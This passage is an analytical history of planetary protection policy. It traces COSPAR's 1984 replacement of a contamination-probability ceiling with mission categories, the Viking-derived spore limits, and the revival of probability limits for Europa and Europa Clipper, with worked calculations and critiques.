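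The proposed categories depended on more than Pg. Titan and most of the Martian surface had the same official value, 10⁻¹⁰, and the atmosphere of Venus had a higher one, 10⁻⁹. But Barengoltz and colleagues gave Mars the highest priority and put Venus and Titan in the group below, partly because the Venus and Titan figures were out of date and Pg was higher at the Martian poles and underground. They also considered how interested biologists were in each body. The formula had no factor for that, although a ceiling could have varied from planet to planet.

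### From the proposal to Decision 7/84

The one-in-a-thousand limit was in COSPAR's policy but not in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, although Barengoltz and colleagues thought it was in both. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) explains that Article IX of the treaty leaves the specific measures to each state. COSPAR could therefore remove the limit by amending its own guidelines, without governments having to renegotiate the treaty.

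The plan was to present the new policy at COSPAR's 1982 meeting in Ottawa. NASA reviewed its policy that year on the advice of the Space Science Board and submitted its proposal to COSPAR. D. L. DeVincenzi and colleagues published the proposal in *Advances in Space Research* in 1983. COSPAR's later policy cites that paper as the source of a statement that closely follows the 1981 draft but omits the draft's opening concession that life elsewhere in the solar system might be unlikely.

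A COSPAR workshop met on 2 July 1984 and proposed new guidelines. COSPAR's life sciences subcommission and then its executive committee approved NASA's recommendations, and COSPAR announced the change in a letter dated 18 July. The change, Internal Decision 7/84, amended one sentence, which Stabekis reproduces. COSPAR deleted the words making "the basic probability of one in one thousand" that a planet would be contaminated "the guiding criterion during the period of biological exploration". It replaced them with a rule that "for certain space mission/target planet combinations" spacecraft must follow contamination controls "in accordance with a specified range of requirements".

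No new probability replaced the old one. The deleted words also appeared in a NASA directive, and most of the new ones came from the 1981 draft, so COSPAR was largely replacing one NASA text with another. According to the National Academies, almost all of COSPAR's substantive guidelines had been based on NASA's science and policy.

COSPAR adopted the five categories as DeVincenzi and colleagues defined them, but left out their list of which missions belonged in each. It wanted the "best multidisciplinary scientific advice" to decide that. COSPAR also left its reporting requirements unchanged. Since 1969 it had asked its members to report the computations they used for each flight, and it dropped the ceiling before it dropped that request. It also kept the clean-room recommendation for the outer planets, which was still in its policy in 2011.

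### How much did uncertainty matter?

People often explain the change by the fact that nobody could know the values in the formula. The National Academies came close to this view in 1992, when they wrote that almost every group to study the problem had worried about the uncertainty of the probabilistic approach. The 1978 committee's objection supports this explanation, as does the 1981 proposal, in which Barengoltz and colleagues called uncertainty the model's main weakness.

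But uncertainty does not explain the timing. Nobody knew Pg in 1964 either, and scientists then responded by setting strict limits. By 1984 they knew more about Mars, Venus and the outer planets. Uncertainty about Pg is also no reason to relax a rule, because the true value could be much higher than the official one as easily as much lower.

The estimates had fallen. *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*, a legal history by Tennen, traces the policy change to the negligible values of Pg that the Board assigned in 1978. In Tennen's view, these values began to make active decontamination the exception rather than the norm, and COSPAR completed the process in 1984. COSPAR's stated reasons fit this account. In Decision 7/84, it said that guidelines must respond to current knowledge of the planets, and it did not mention uncertainty about the parameters.

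Lower estimates of the probability of growth (Pg) also made the calculation pointless for missions such as Galileo, whose teams had to prepare the analysis even though the missions were sure to pass. Measuring Pg well would not have made the calculation useful if the result was still as low as 10⁻¹⁴.

The plans for Mars suggest that this mattered a great deal. Barengoltz and colleagues still wanted a contamination analysis for Mars landers, although Pg was as hard to estimate for Mars as anywhere else. Uncertainty was therefore probably not their only objection to the calculation. It may still have been one, since they hoped to replace some of the parameters with "hard" values and hadn't decided how far to move away from probabilities. But they were willing to tolerate uncertainty where they thought the risk was worth analysing.

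Sterns (1999), in *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology*, doubted that relaxing the rules was prudent. Sterns, who was Tennen's law partner, accepted that decontamination was expensive and policies should change with the evidence. But no spacecraft had collected data on the surface of Mars for more than 20 years after Viking. Sterns also thought NASA had relied too heavily on Pg, the probability of growth, because a microbe that merely survived might still affect native life. When scientists can't settle how large a risk is, Sterns argued, deciding how much to accept is partly political.

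This criticism is strongest for Mars, because the 1981 proposal relied on recent measurements for Venus and Titan. Dropping the ceiling also did not remove the need to choose an acceptable level of risk, which the old policy had stated explicitly.

Brener and Cockell (2025), in *Rethinking planetary protection*, raise a more fundamental objection that would apply even if scientists knew a great deal. They argue that growth is essentially a yes-or-no matter, because microbes either reproduce faster than they die in a given environment or they don't. Multiplying a huge number of microbes by a tiny Pg can therefore mislead. They propose calculating how long a population would last before dying out. This is a good criticism of treating each microbe as an independent chance of growth, and it resembles Harrison and North's complaint about linked fates. But scientists can still be unsure whether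 the answer is yes or no, and a probability can express that doubt. The alternative also requires birth and death rates under the conditions on each planet, many of which Brener and Cockell acknowledge are unknown.

This suggests that uncertainty gave NASA a good reason to distrust the formula, while the lower estimates made it seem safe to drop. The wish to spare projects unnecessary work gave NASA a reason to act when it did. The documents don't show how much each factor contributed, and Barengoltz and colleagues called their reasons closely related and interdependent.

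We can only infer whether NASA and COSPAR would have abandoned the formula if the estimates had risen, because nobody faced that situation. If Viking had found damp soil and organic compounds, and the Board had raised Pg to 10⁻⁴, an allocation of 10⁻⁴ would have allowed a lander to release an average of one microbe. The Stanford model estimated that Viking would release about 15, so a similar lander would have exceeded that limit.

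The 1978 committee's objection would have been just as strong, since the committee would still have known almost nothing about which microbes might grow or where. But NASA could no longer have called the calculation unnecessary work, and dropping the ceiling would have looked like removing a limit because a mission could not meet it. COSPAR would probably have kept some numerical limit for Mars, or replaced it with a rule at least as strict, such as heating every lander. The plan for samples brought back to Earth, where concern was greatest, suggests a strict rule. Barengoltz and colleagues wanted an "absolute prohibition of impact" and sealed containers for those samples, rather than an acceptable probability of an accident. The later treatment of Jupiter's moon Europa, which may have an ocean under its ice, suggests that a numerical limit would have survived. Brener and Cockell report that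 the estimated probability of the Europa Clipper spacecraft contaminating the moon was 2.25 × 10⁻⁵.

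## How the mission categories work and which numbers they keep

The categories replaced a calculation with a few questions about where a spacecraft is going and what it will do there. Barengoltz and colleagues set out the questions as a flowchart in their 1981 proposal. They first graded each body by how much it interested biologists. A body of active interest might have native life, or its precursors or remains. A body of minimal interest might have only the precursors or remains, and some bodies had none of these.

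A planner then answers up to four questions:

1. Will the spacecraft touch another body and then come back to Earth? If so, the mission is in Category V.
2. If it will not, is any target of biological interest? If none is, the mission is in Category I.
3. Is any target of active interest, or is there serious concern about contaminating it? If not, the mission is in Category II.
4. Will the spacecraft touch that target? The mission is in Category III if it won't and Category IV if it will.

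An orbiter counts as touching its target if the plan is to let it fall onto it at the end of the mission. A mission with several targets goes into the highest category that any target requires, but the requirements are lighter at the less important targets.

The next table follows the newest version of the policy, which COSPAR (2026) approved in November 2025.

| Category | Missions covered | Example | Main duties |
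|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for understanding chemical evolution or the origin of life | Mercury orbiter | Documents, and a flight path that keeps rocket stages from hitting protected bodies |
| II | Any mission to a body of significant interest, where the chance of harmful contamination is remote | Jupiter probe | As for I, with a short plan and reports that record any impact site; clean rooms for the outer planets |
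| III | Flybys and orbiters, where that chance is significant | Mars orbiter | Fuller documents, clean rooms, control of accidental impacts, a list of organic materials and sometimes fewer microbes |
| IV | Landers and probes, where that chance is significant | Mars lander | As for III, with microbe counts, an analysis of the probability of contamination and possibly partial sterilization |
| V | Any mission that returns samples | Mars sample return | Outbound duties from I to IV; for a "restricted" return, also sealed containment and no destructive impact on Earth |

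The categories depend heavily on whether the chance of contamination is remote or significant, and COSPAR defines both terms without numbers. The chance is remote if there is nowhere that Earth organisms could survive and replicate, or if they are very unlikely to reach such a place. It is significant if there are places where contamination would spoil the evidence and a plausible way for it to reach them.

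### What has changed since 1984

The five categories have kept their basic form, but some of the wording has changed. In the 1984 version, as the National Academies summarized it, a body could qualify for Categories III and IV because it was of scientific interest or because scientists saw a significant chance of contamination. The 2026 definitions mention only the chance of contamination. COSPAR (2024) also changed "requirements" to "guidelines" and allowed missions to tailor their controls. The 2024 version still relied on "scientific opinion" to judge the chance of contamination, while the 2026 version relies on "scientific consensus". The newer wording makes it less clear which category a body belongs in when scientists disagree.

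Category I originally involved no duties. The 1984 table, reprinted in the National Academies' *Additional Related Information*, assigned only the Sun, Mercury and Pluto to it and left every other target "to be determined". Several of these assignments have since changed. The middle column below comes from a 2003 COSPAR table that the National Academies reproduced.

| Body | 1981 proposal | 2003 policy | 2026 policy |
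|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | I | I | II |
| Venus | II | I | II |
| Pluto | I | II | III or IV, unless an analysis supports II |
| Europa | II | III or IV | III or IV, unless an analysis supports II |
| Mars | III or IV | III or IV | III or IV |

For Pluto and Europa, the analysis has to include a probability, so COSPAR has brought calculation back for icy bodies.

### Classifying three missions

A Mercury orbiter is the easiest case. It won't return to Earth, and biologists have no interest in Mercury, so the mission falls in Category I. Under the 1981 proposal, the project would only have had to write to NASA asking for that classification.

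A Mercury mission's route can affect its category and requirements. Messenger and BepiColombo, the two spacecraft sent to orbit Mercury, both flew past Venus on the way, and COSPAR counts such a pass as a flyby. Under the 1981 rule for missions with several targets, such a mission belongs in Category II. If the spacecraft also flew past Mars, its engineers would have to calculate the chance of hitting Mars by accident.

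Galileo, the orbiter and probe bound for Jupiter, would not return to Earth either. Barengoltz and colleagues considered Jupiter and its moons of minimal interest, so they answered no to the third question and put the mission in Category II. They did not need to ask the fourth question, although the probe would certainly touch Jupiter. The project would have had to write a plan and three reports, the last recording where each piece of hardware came down. They thought this record would be the main protection for later research.

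Under the rules that applied in 1981, the Galileo project had to keep its orbiter from hitting Jupiter but could choose a moon to crash it into. The proposed policy would have let the project simply declare the final target. Galileo reached Jupiter in 1995, and its measurements gave strong evidence of a salty ocean under Europa's ice. In September 2003, NASA flew the orbiter into Jupiter so that it could not hit Europa, nearly the reverse of the earlier rule.

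The classification was reasonable when Barengoltz and colleagues made it, but it was wrong for Europa. Galileo was already at Jupiter, so NASA could not clean it and could only change where it ended up. That worked because the orbiter still had fuel and responded to commands. If it had failed in an orbit that crossed Europa's, a new category would have made no difference.

The contamination formula would probably have done no better than the category before launch, because both methods depended on the same belief about Europa. Galileo would have passed the formula's test easily. The old procedure did require a new analysis after each encounter, which would have given the project a regular occasion to reconsider, whereas a category stays the same until somebody reviews it. Barengoltz and colleagues listed events that should prompt a review, such as new evidence that a body might have life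 or the approval of an experiment to look for it.

COSPAR did not apply its 2026 changes to missions already in flight or nearly ready to launch. It is much stricter about samples. If new findings move a mission from unrestricted to restricted return and nobody can ensure that the sample will come back safely, the mission should abandon the sample.

The third case is a lander that will carry a camera and weather instruments to a dry plain on Mars. It won't come back, Mars is of active interest, and the spacecraft will touch the surface, so the mission is in Category IV. The planner then has to choose among three subcategories:

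- IVa is for landers that do not look for living Martian organisms.
- IVb is for landers that do.
- IVc is for missions that enter a special region, where Earth organisms could probably multiply or Martian life might well exist.

This lander is in Category IVa. Its surfaces may carry up to 300,000 spores in total and an average of up to 300 per square metre. The whole spacecraft may carry up to 500,000, including spores between joined parts and inside solid materials.

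If the project added an instrument to look for life, the lander would move to IVb, where the surface limit is 30 spores. The same limit applies in IVc. The project can apply the limit to the whole lander or, in many cases, only to the parts that handle samples or touch the special region, as long as it protects those parts from recontamination.

### Why the limit is 300,000 spores

Only microbes that survive 15 minutes at 80 °C and then form colonies within 72 hours on a plate of nutrients at 32 °C count towards these limits. The two surface limits in IVa allow the same number of spores on a lander with 300,000 / 300 = 1,000 square metres of surface. On any smaller surface, the limit per square metre is stricter. A lander with 100 square metres of surface, for example, could carry only 30,000 spores on it.

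The numbers come from Viking. Its engineers cleaned the surfaces of each lander and assembled it in clean rooms, where filters removed nearly all microbes from the air and workers wore surgical clothing. They then sealed the lander in a protective shell and baked it. The National Academies explain that the cleaning was meant to shorten the baking, because a lander with fewer microbes needed less time at high temperature.

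In 1992 the National Academies recommended that landers not looking for life be cleaned to the same level as the Viking landers, but not baked. COSPAR agreed and split landers into categories IVa and IVb, then added IVc in 2002. The limit for a IVa lander is therefore roughly the number of spores a Viking lander carried just before it was baked.

The limit of 30 comes from applying a ten-thousandfold reduction to that number:

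300,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 30

According to the National Academies, engineers count spores before the heating and then use the known effect of the treatment to calculate how many should be left. Nobody therefore has to find and count the 30 spores.

A limit based on an earlier spacecraft is practical because engineers know they can meet it. Even the full Viking treatment, including baking, caused no instrument failures, and its estimated cost was 5 to 15 per cent of the mission's. But engineers can't tell from that record whether 300,000 spores is a safe number for Mars, or whether 3 million would have been just as safe.

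COSPAR now says the limits come from a probability-based approach intended to achieve a probability of 10⁻⁴ for "suitable growth conditions at Mars". It cites the 1992 report among its sources, which is odd because that report recommended abandoning the probability calculation. Viking's limits did come from a probability calculation, but its engineers met them by baking the landers, a step that Category IVa does not include.

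The new rule allowed far fewer microbes on a lander than the old formula did. For a lander with 100 square metres of surface, the rule recommended by the 1992 task group allows 30,000 spores, while the group's worked example of the formula allowed 10¹¹ microbes. Not all microbes are spores, but even with 1,000 other microbes for every spore, the total would be about 3 × 10⁷, more than 3,000 times below the formula's limit. The extra cleanliness was mainly a precaution against dead cells, which the formula ignored.

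### Limits for orbiters

Mars orbiters still have to meet limits stated as probabilities. Under the 2026 policy, the chance that any part of the spacecraft hits Mars should be no more than 1 per cent in the first 20 years after launch and no more than 5 per cent between 20 and 50 years. Rocket stages have a stricter limit of 10⁻⁴ over 50 years.

The National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) gives the earlier version of the rule, in which an orbiter needed a 99 per cent chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and a 95 per cent chance of staying in orbit for 50. Read literally, the new wording is slightly looser because the two periods have separate limits, so the total chance of an impact can reach nearly 6 per cent instead of 5.

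Both versions are far looser than the 1964 Florence limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which was based on the assumption that any crash would contaminate the planet. The present limits make sense only if contamination after a crash is fairly unlikely. If the total chance of contamination must stay below 10⁻³ and the chance of a crash is 6 per cent, no more than about 1 crash in 60 can contaminate the planet.

An orbiter is exempt from the impact limits if it meets the spore limits for a IVa lander. Engineers can therefore choose between a cleaner spacecraft and a longer-lasting orbit, but nobody has to show that the two are equally safe.

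### The growth estimate inside a spore limit

The same reasoning applies to landers. In 2006 the National Academies pointed out that fixing both the level of cleanliness and the limit on the probability of contamination (Pc) implies a value for the probability of growth (Pg).

Suppose a lander carries the full 300,000 surface spores and is certain to reach Mars. The 1992 task group's ranges allow a 1 in 10 chance that a spore survives the flight and a 1 in 100 chance that it then gets into the soil. The lander releases an average of

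3 × 10⁵ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 300

living spores. If the permitted Pc is 10⁻⁴, as it was for each Viking spacecraft, the highest acceptable Pg is

10⁻⁴ / 300 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

Anyone who accepts both the spore limit and a Pc of 10⁻⁴ is therefore assuming that a released spore has less than about a 1 in 3 million chance of growing. With COSPAR's general ceiling of 10⁻³, the limit on that chance would be about 1 in 300,000.

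This is a useful check on whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Someone who accepts the 1978 estimate for the Martian surface, below 10⁻¹⁰, should conclude that a modern lander at the limit has a Pc more than 3,000 times lower than NASA allowed Viking. Someone who prefers the 10⁻⁶ that NASA used for Viking should conclude that the same lander has a Pc of 3 × 10⁻⁴, three times what NASA allowed Viking.

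The spore count may understate the number of microbes on a lander. The National Academies noted that growing microbes in a laboratory can miss as many as 99 per cent of a population. If a lander carried 100 times as many microbes as the spore count, all as hardy as the spores, the highest acceptable Pg would fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Many of the uncounted microbes are probably less hardy, so this correction is likely too large, but nobody knows by how much.

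For a special region, the limit of 30 spores gives a highest acceptable Pg of about 3 × 10⁻³ with the other values unchanged. The two limits would give the same protection if microbes were 10,000 times as likely to grow in a special region as elsewhere. That may be reasonable, but the factor came from the reduction in spores that Viking's heating had to achieve, and nobody derived it by comparing special regions with other ground.

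A lander that meets the spore limit still has some chance of starting a colony, and that chance still depends on Pg. The limits may never have been meant to imply anything about growth, since the 1992 task group was more worried about false signs of life. Avoiding those false signs is a good reason to keep landers clean.

### What planners gained and what they lost

For most missions the categories were an improvement. No plausible probability of microbial growth on Mercury would justify sterilizing a spacecraft, so there is little point in arguing whether it is 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁵. A project team can look up its requirements before it designs the hardware, and scientific advisers no longer have to invent probabilities. A spore count is also much easier to check than an estimate of whether a microbe will find water on another planet.

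The 1992 task group called the categories a "significant step forward" in simplifying procedures. Mars missions benefited less than others, because Category IV still requires an analysis of the probability of contamination. NASA's planetary protection officer also assigns some of the values. In 2006, for example, engineers used standard densities based on data from before Viking instead of measuring the number of microbes inside solid materials.

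The most serious loss is that nobody has to add up the risks across missions. The old ceiling covered every mission to a planet, so each new lander used up part of a fixed total. Under the categories, each lander may carry up to 300,000 surface spores, however many landers are sent. In the example above, a Pg of 3 × 10⁻⁷ gives each lander a risk of about 10⁻⁴. Ten such landers would reach the old ceiling of 10⁻³, and fifty would reach five times that ceiling.

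COSPAR still uses 10⁻³ as its general guideline when a mission needs a numerical limit and no other applies. The original period of biological exploration had a fixed end, but for Mars the period now runs for 50 years from each launch. Each mission starts its own period, so there is no final date by which all the risks must add up to less than 10⁻³. A regulator could fix this without going back to the full formula, for instance by limiting the total number of spores that all missions may land in a decade.

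The boundaries between categories also mean that a small difference in judgement can greatly change the work required. A lander mostly needs documents if scientists call the chance of contaminating a body remote, but it needs spore counts and perhaps partial sterilization if they call the chance significant. Two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of two could choose different categories, and neither would have to state an estimate. Under the formula, a twofold difference in Pg changed the permitted number of microbes by a factor of two.

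The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) quotes a NASA review board that asked in 2019 how much of Mars could move from Category IV to Category II. The board objected that NASA had treated every American landing there as having a significant chance of contaminating places where later missions would look for life, although research had found many areas to be of little concern.

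Answering the board requires estimates of how far microbes can travel and how long they survive. The National Academies found that ultraviolet light kills most exposed microbes within hours or days, and adopted a survival time of one to two Martian days on the surface. A steady wind of 10 metres per second would carry dust about 1,800 kilometres in two Martian days, so a dry landing site might still need a wide buffer around it. Dust could also shield some microbes from the light. Sagan and colleagues argued over much the same questions about survival and spread in the 1960s, and planners now need the answers to set the boundaries between categories.

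## Why contamination probabilities returned for ocean moons and sample return

After the Galileo probe found evidence of an ocean under Europa's ice, NASA needed to know how clean a spacecraft sent there should be. A National Academies task group reported on this in 2000. Its members all wanted to protect Europa but could not agree on extending the existing mission categories to it, so the majority went back to a limit on the probability of contamination.

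### Why the task group chose a probability

Putting a mission in a category requires fairly detailed knowledge of its target, and the majority thought nobody knew enough about Europa. The National Academies' *Recommended Planetary Protection Strategy for Europa* gives the majority's reasons for treating it as a special case. If a single ocean lies under the whole surface, a microbe that gets in anywhere could colonize all of it. Geological activity might carry material down from the surface, and a crash might bury debris deeply enough to shield it from radiation.

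The majority recommended that every mission to Europa keep the probability of contaminating the ocean with a living Earth organism below 10⁻⁴. The limit had no end date, because Europa's surface is roughly 10 to 100 million years old and material on it may eventually sink into the ocean.

Two groups of members disagreed, for different reasons. One thought the existing categories were broad enough. It wanted engineers to clean orbiters and simple landers to the level Viking had reached before it was baked, and to sterilize only landers that looked for life or dug deep. The other group argued that no known organism could survive the cold, dryness and radiation of the journey and then multiply in a salty ocean under enormous pressure. It considered the chance of growth indistinguishable from zero, but would still have accepted Viking-level cleaning.

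The 1978 committee had treated ignorance as a reason to stop assigning probabilities, but in 2000 it was a reason to adopt a probability limit. By 1984, however, very low estimates of growth had made the calculation seem safe to drop, and nobody could be as confident about Europa.

The limit on the final risk was also more practical than a limit on the number of spores at launch, because it let engineers account for the microbes that Jupiter's radiation belts would kill.

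The task group took the figure of 10⁻⁴ from COSPAR's old resolutions but applied it to a different event. The 1964 limit was on the chance that a lander carried any living organism, which is much harder to meet than the same limit on the chance of contaminating an ocean. A later committee, in the National Research Council's *Current Status of Planetary Protection Policies for Icy Bodies* (2012), found no recorded rationale for 10⁻⁴ and could not produce a quantitative one. The committee still kept the number, partly because Viking and the Jupiter orbiter Juno had shown that missions could meet it.

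### Seven factors and four classes of microbe

To show how NASA might check a mission against the limit, the task group worked through an example in the National Academies' *Calculating the Probability of Contamination, Pc*. It is a longer version of the contamination formula. The number of microbes that grow in the ocean is the number on the spacecraft multiplied by seven factors:

N(grow) = N(launch) × F1 × F2 × F3 × F4 × F5 × F6 × F7

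| Factor | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Living cells for each one that grows in a laboratory | 1,000 |
| F2 | Fraction left after treating the whole spacecraft | 1, since the example assumes no treatment |
| F3 | Fraction that survives the cruise to Jupiter | 0.1 to 1, depending on the microbe |
| F4 | Fraction that survives radiation near and on Europa | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵, depending on the microbe |
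| F5 | Probability of landing at a geologically active site | 0.1 |
| F6 | Fraction buried under at least a metre of ice | 0.5 |
| F7 | Probability that a microbe survives and multiplies in the ocean | 10⁻⁶ |

The task group did the calculation separately for four classes of microbe because the classes differ widely in their resistance to radiation. A dose of 0.1 megarads (Mrad) kills 99.9 per cent of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, while some of the hardiest bacteria survive several megarads. The example assumes that every part of the spacecraft receives 7 Mrad.

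| Class | Number that would grow in a laboratory | F3 | F4 | Expected number that grow on Europa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common microbes | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ordinary hardy spores | 3 × 10⁶ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Radiation-resistant spores | 3 × 10³ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Highly radiation-resistant microbes that do not form spores | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 0.5 | 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

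The starting number of spores is ten times the surface limit for a Mars lander, because the task group assumed that ocean water would eventually corrode the spacecraft and release even microbes inside solid parts. It assumed 50 common microbes for every spore. It had no data for the two resistant classes, so it arbitrarily set each at 0.1 per cent of a larger class.

For the most resistant microbes, the calculation is

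1.5 × 10⁵ × 10³ × 1 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁵

The other classes add almost nothing, so the total is also 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the imaginary mission meets the limit. Nearly all of the calculated risk comes from one class whose size the task group guessed.

A modest error in the radiation dose received by one shielded component could change the result from a clear pass to a clear failure. At 6 Mrad, the most resistant microbes are 100 times more likely to survive, which raises the total to about 3.8 × 10⁻³, or 38 times the limit. At 8 Mrad, the total is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

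F7, the chance that a microbe survives and multiplies in the ocean, is a new form of the old probability of growth. The task group said it had "hazarded a guess" at F7, which it made by combining four narrower guesses. It assumed that 20 per cent of the microbes would survive conditions in the ocean, that the ocean had a 50 per cent chance of containing every nutrient they needed, that 1 in 1,000 could use the available energy, and that 1 in 100 of those otherwise suited to the ocean could grow.

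Without this factor, the same calculation gives an average of 37.5 living microbes reaching the ocean. The example therefore passes only because the task group thought growth was so unlikely. NASA's later rule defined contamination as introducing a single living microbe into liquid water, whether or not it grows. By that definition, the imaginary spacecraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of contaminating Europa, a thousand times the limit, because landing at an active site would deliver hundreds of living microbes.

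The task group was open about most of this. It called its values plausible but not definitive and left NASA to find better ones. It made no allowance for uncertainty in the values and explicitly assumed that all the factors were independent.

COSPAR held two workshops on icy bodies in 2009, and in March 2011 it adopted the 10⁻⁴ limit for missions to these bodies, with a simplified list of factors for estimating the probability of contamination. Missions to Europa and Enceladus, a moon of Saturn that sprays icy material into space, needed specific measures to meet the limit. Missions to Ganymede, Titan and several other large icy bodies could stay in Category II if their planners showed that the risk was below the limit.

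The list was only a minimum, and a mission could add factors. Juno met the limit only after its analysts added the chance that microbes would survive a high-speed crash into Europa. This factor was reasonable to include, and they calculated it with numerical simulations. But a project close to the limit has a strong incentive to look for another factor below 1, and much less incentive to look for another route by which microbes could reach the water.

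### The objections of 2012

NASA then asked the National Research Council to review the method. The review committee's main recommendation, in a 2012 National Academies report, was to stop multiplying microbe counts and probabilities unless scientific data "unequivocally define" every factor's value, its variation and its independence from the others, a standard that few risk calculations in any field could meet.

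The committee thought it impossible to put confident values on most of the factors, even to within orders of magnitude. The possible exception was the chance of landing at an active site, which geologists can estimate from the surface. Even the number of microbes at launch was uncertain, because laboratories can grow only a small fraction of the kinds that exist. If that number is uncertain by three or four orders of magnitude, so is the final probability. The 2000 result was less than three times below the limit, so a far smaller error would be enough to put it over. The task group had already multiplied its counts by a guessed factor of 1,000 to allow for cells that do not grow in a laboratory.

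The committee also objected to treating survival in vacuum and under radiation as independent. Microbes that tolerate drying out often tolerate radiation too, so those that survive the cruise are a hardier group than those that left Earth. Multiplying the two survival rates counts some of the same deaths twice and understates the risk.

This is correct, but it makes little difference to the 2000 example. The fraction that survives both hazards can't exceed the fraction that survives radiation alone. For the most resistant class, the task group assumed that half survive the cruise, so ignoring the connection can understate the risk from that class by at most a factor of two. The total would then be about 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is still within the limit.

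The connection between radiation and burial, which the committee also mentioned, could matter much more. Ice shields debris from radiation. According to the 2000 task group, debris 10 centimetres deep would take 90 years to receive 7 Mrad, and debris a metre deep would take 7,000 years. The microbes most likely to reach the ocean are therefore the ones that receive the least radiation on the surface. At a dose of 4 Mrad, 1 in 10 of the most resistant microbes survive, compared with 1 in 100,000 at 7 Mrad. If one in a thousand of these resistant microbes sat in a shielded part that received only 4 Mrad before the ice covered it, they would add about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ to the expected number, enough on their own for the mission to fail the contamination requirement.

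### One spacecraft, one landing site

The committee also objected to how the formula counts microbes. They all travel on one spacecraft, so if it comes down at an active site, most of the survivors may reach the water, but none will if it comes down elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 microbes survive the journey and the spacecraft has a 10⁻⁴ chance of hitting an active site, where all of them would reach the ocean. The expected number delivered is

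1,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1

But the probability of delivering any microbes is only 10⁻⁴, a thousand times lower.

Harrison and North had found the same kind of error in the formula for Mars, but the landing site shows its practical effect more clearly. If engineers clean this spacecraft until only ten microbes survive, the formula gives a hundredfold improvement, but the chance of contaminating the ocean is still 10⁻⁴. Cleaning helps only when there is a good chance that no microbe survives. With an average of 0.01 survivors, the probability falls to about 10⁻⁶.

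The error is sometimes small. In the 2000 example, each microbe that reached the ocean had a one-in-a-million chance of growing, so even several hundred arrivals would be unlikely to start a colony. The formula then gives nearly the right answer, provided the microbes' chances of growing are independent. The error is large when contamination is defined as the arrival of a single living microbe and the spacecraft carries many.

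### Seven yes-or-no questions

The committee wanted to replace the formula with a decision tree. Its questions, which the National Academies list in the summary of the 2012 report, are roughly these:

1. Does the destination lack liquid water?
2. Does it lack any of the chemical elements that life on Earth requires?
3. Are its physical conditions outside the known limits for life on Earth?
4. Does it lack a usable source of chemical energy?
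5. Is the probability that the spacecraft touches a habitable environment within 1,000 years less than 10⁻⁴?
6. Are there too few complex nutrients for microbes damaged by radiation and drying to recover?
7. Would heating the spacecraft at 60 °C for five hours eliminate every kind of microbe that could multiply there?

If any answer is yes, the mission needs only routine cleaning and, if the yes comes only at the last question, the mild heating. If every answer is no, engineers have to heat the whole spacecraft above 110 °C for 30 hours. If they can't, the mission needs a new design or doesn't fly.

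The decision tree lets a geologist answer the question about water without estimating anything about bacteria. A new discovery changes the answer to one question, whereas its effect would be hard to see in a long product of probabilities. The committee also avoided the error about shared landing sites by asking whether the spacecraft touches a habitable place, regardless of how many microbes it carries.

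But the National Research Council's *Hierarchical Decisions for Planetary Protection* (2012) explains that the question about contact still requires a calculated probability. Planners have to calculate it separately for each mission, from the mission's design and the target's geology. This is probably the decisive question for Europa. The committee regarded Europa as potentially habitable, so the first four questions don't exempt a mission there, and its planners must again estimate a probability and compare it with 10⁻⁴.

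Yes-or-no answers also don't show how sure the scientists are. The committee wanted each answer to follow the preponderance of the data. Under a literal reading of that standard, scientists who are 60 per cent sure that a moon lacks an essential element could answer yes, and an uncleaned spacecraft could go there despite a 40 per cent chance that they are wrong. In practice they would surely ask for stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on what risk is acceptable, and the tree doesn't specify that.

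Errors can accumulate across yes-or-no questions as well as through multiplying probabilities. Any yes releases the mission, so if each of the seven questions has an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistaken yes, the chance of at least one is nearly 7 per cent. A mistaken yes doesn't guarantee contamination.

The question about heating is hard because it requires knowing which microbes could grow on the target and how much heat kills them. The committee recommended research on how long it takes to kill the spores of cold-loving bacteria at 40 to 80 °C, and on whether there are unknown types of these bacteria.

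COSPAR kept its probability limit instead of replacing it with the tree. Rettberg, Antunes and colleagues (2019) reviewed the rules for a project funded by the European Commission in *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest*. Compliance still depended on conservative estimates of poorly known parameters, and they wanted project teams to have parameters that were traceable, testable and measurable. They also explained that contamination is a more serious problem for ocean moons than for Mars, because it would probably stay local on Mars but could become global in an ocean.

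### How Europa Clipper met the limit

Europa Clipper, the first mission designed specifically for Europa, had to satisfy the limit that the 2012 committee had criticized. NASA launched the spacecraft in 2024 to orbit Jupiter and fly past Europa more than 40 times, often at a height of about 25 kilometres. It is not supposed to touch the moon, but it could crash there if it failed at the wrong moment.

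The *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) explains that the project had to keep the probability of introducing one living microbe into liquid water below 10⁻⁴. The JPL team used probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed for nuclear power. It breaks an accident into events and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it.

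The assessment combined three models. One estimated the chance that the spacecraft would fail and then hit Europa. Another estimated the chance that geological activity would disturb the crash site. The third, a biological model, estimated whether any microbes would still be alive. The team calculated the risk for each spacecraft manoeuvre and added the results.

The geological model divides Europa into squares of one square kilometre. If the average age of the surface is 20 million years, the young end of the plausible range, each square has a 1 in 20 million chance of being resurfaced in any year. Over 1,000 years the probability is

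1 − e^(−1,000 / 20,000,000) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

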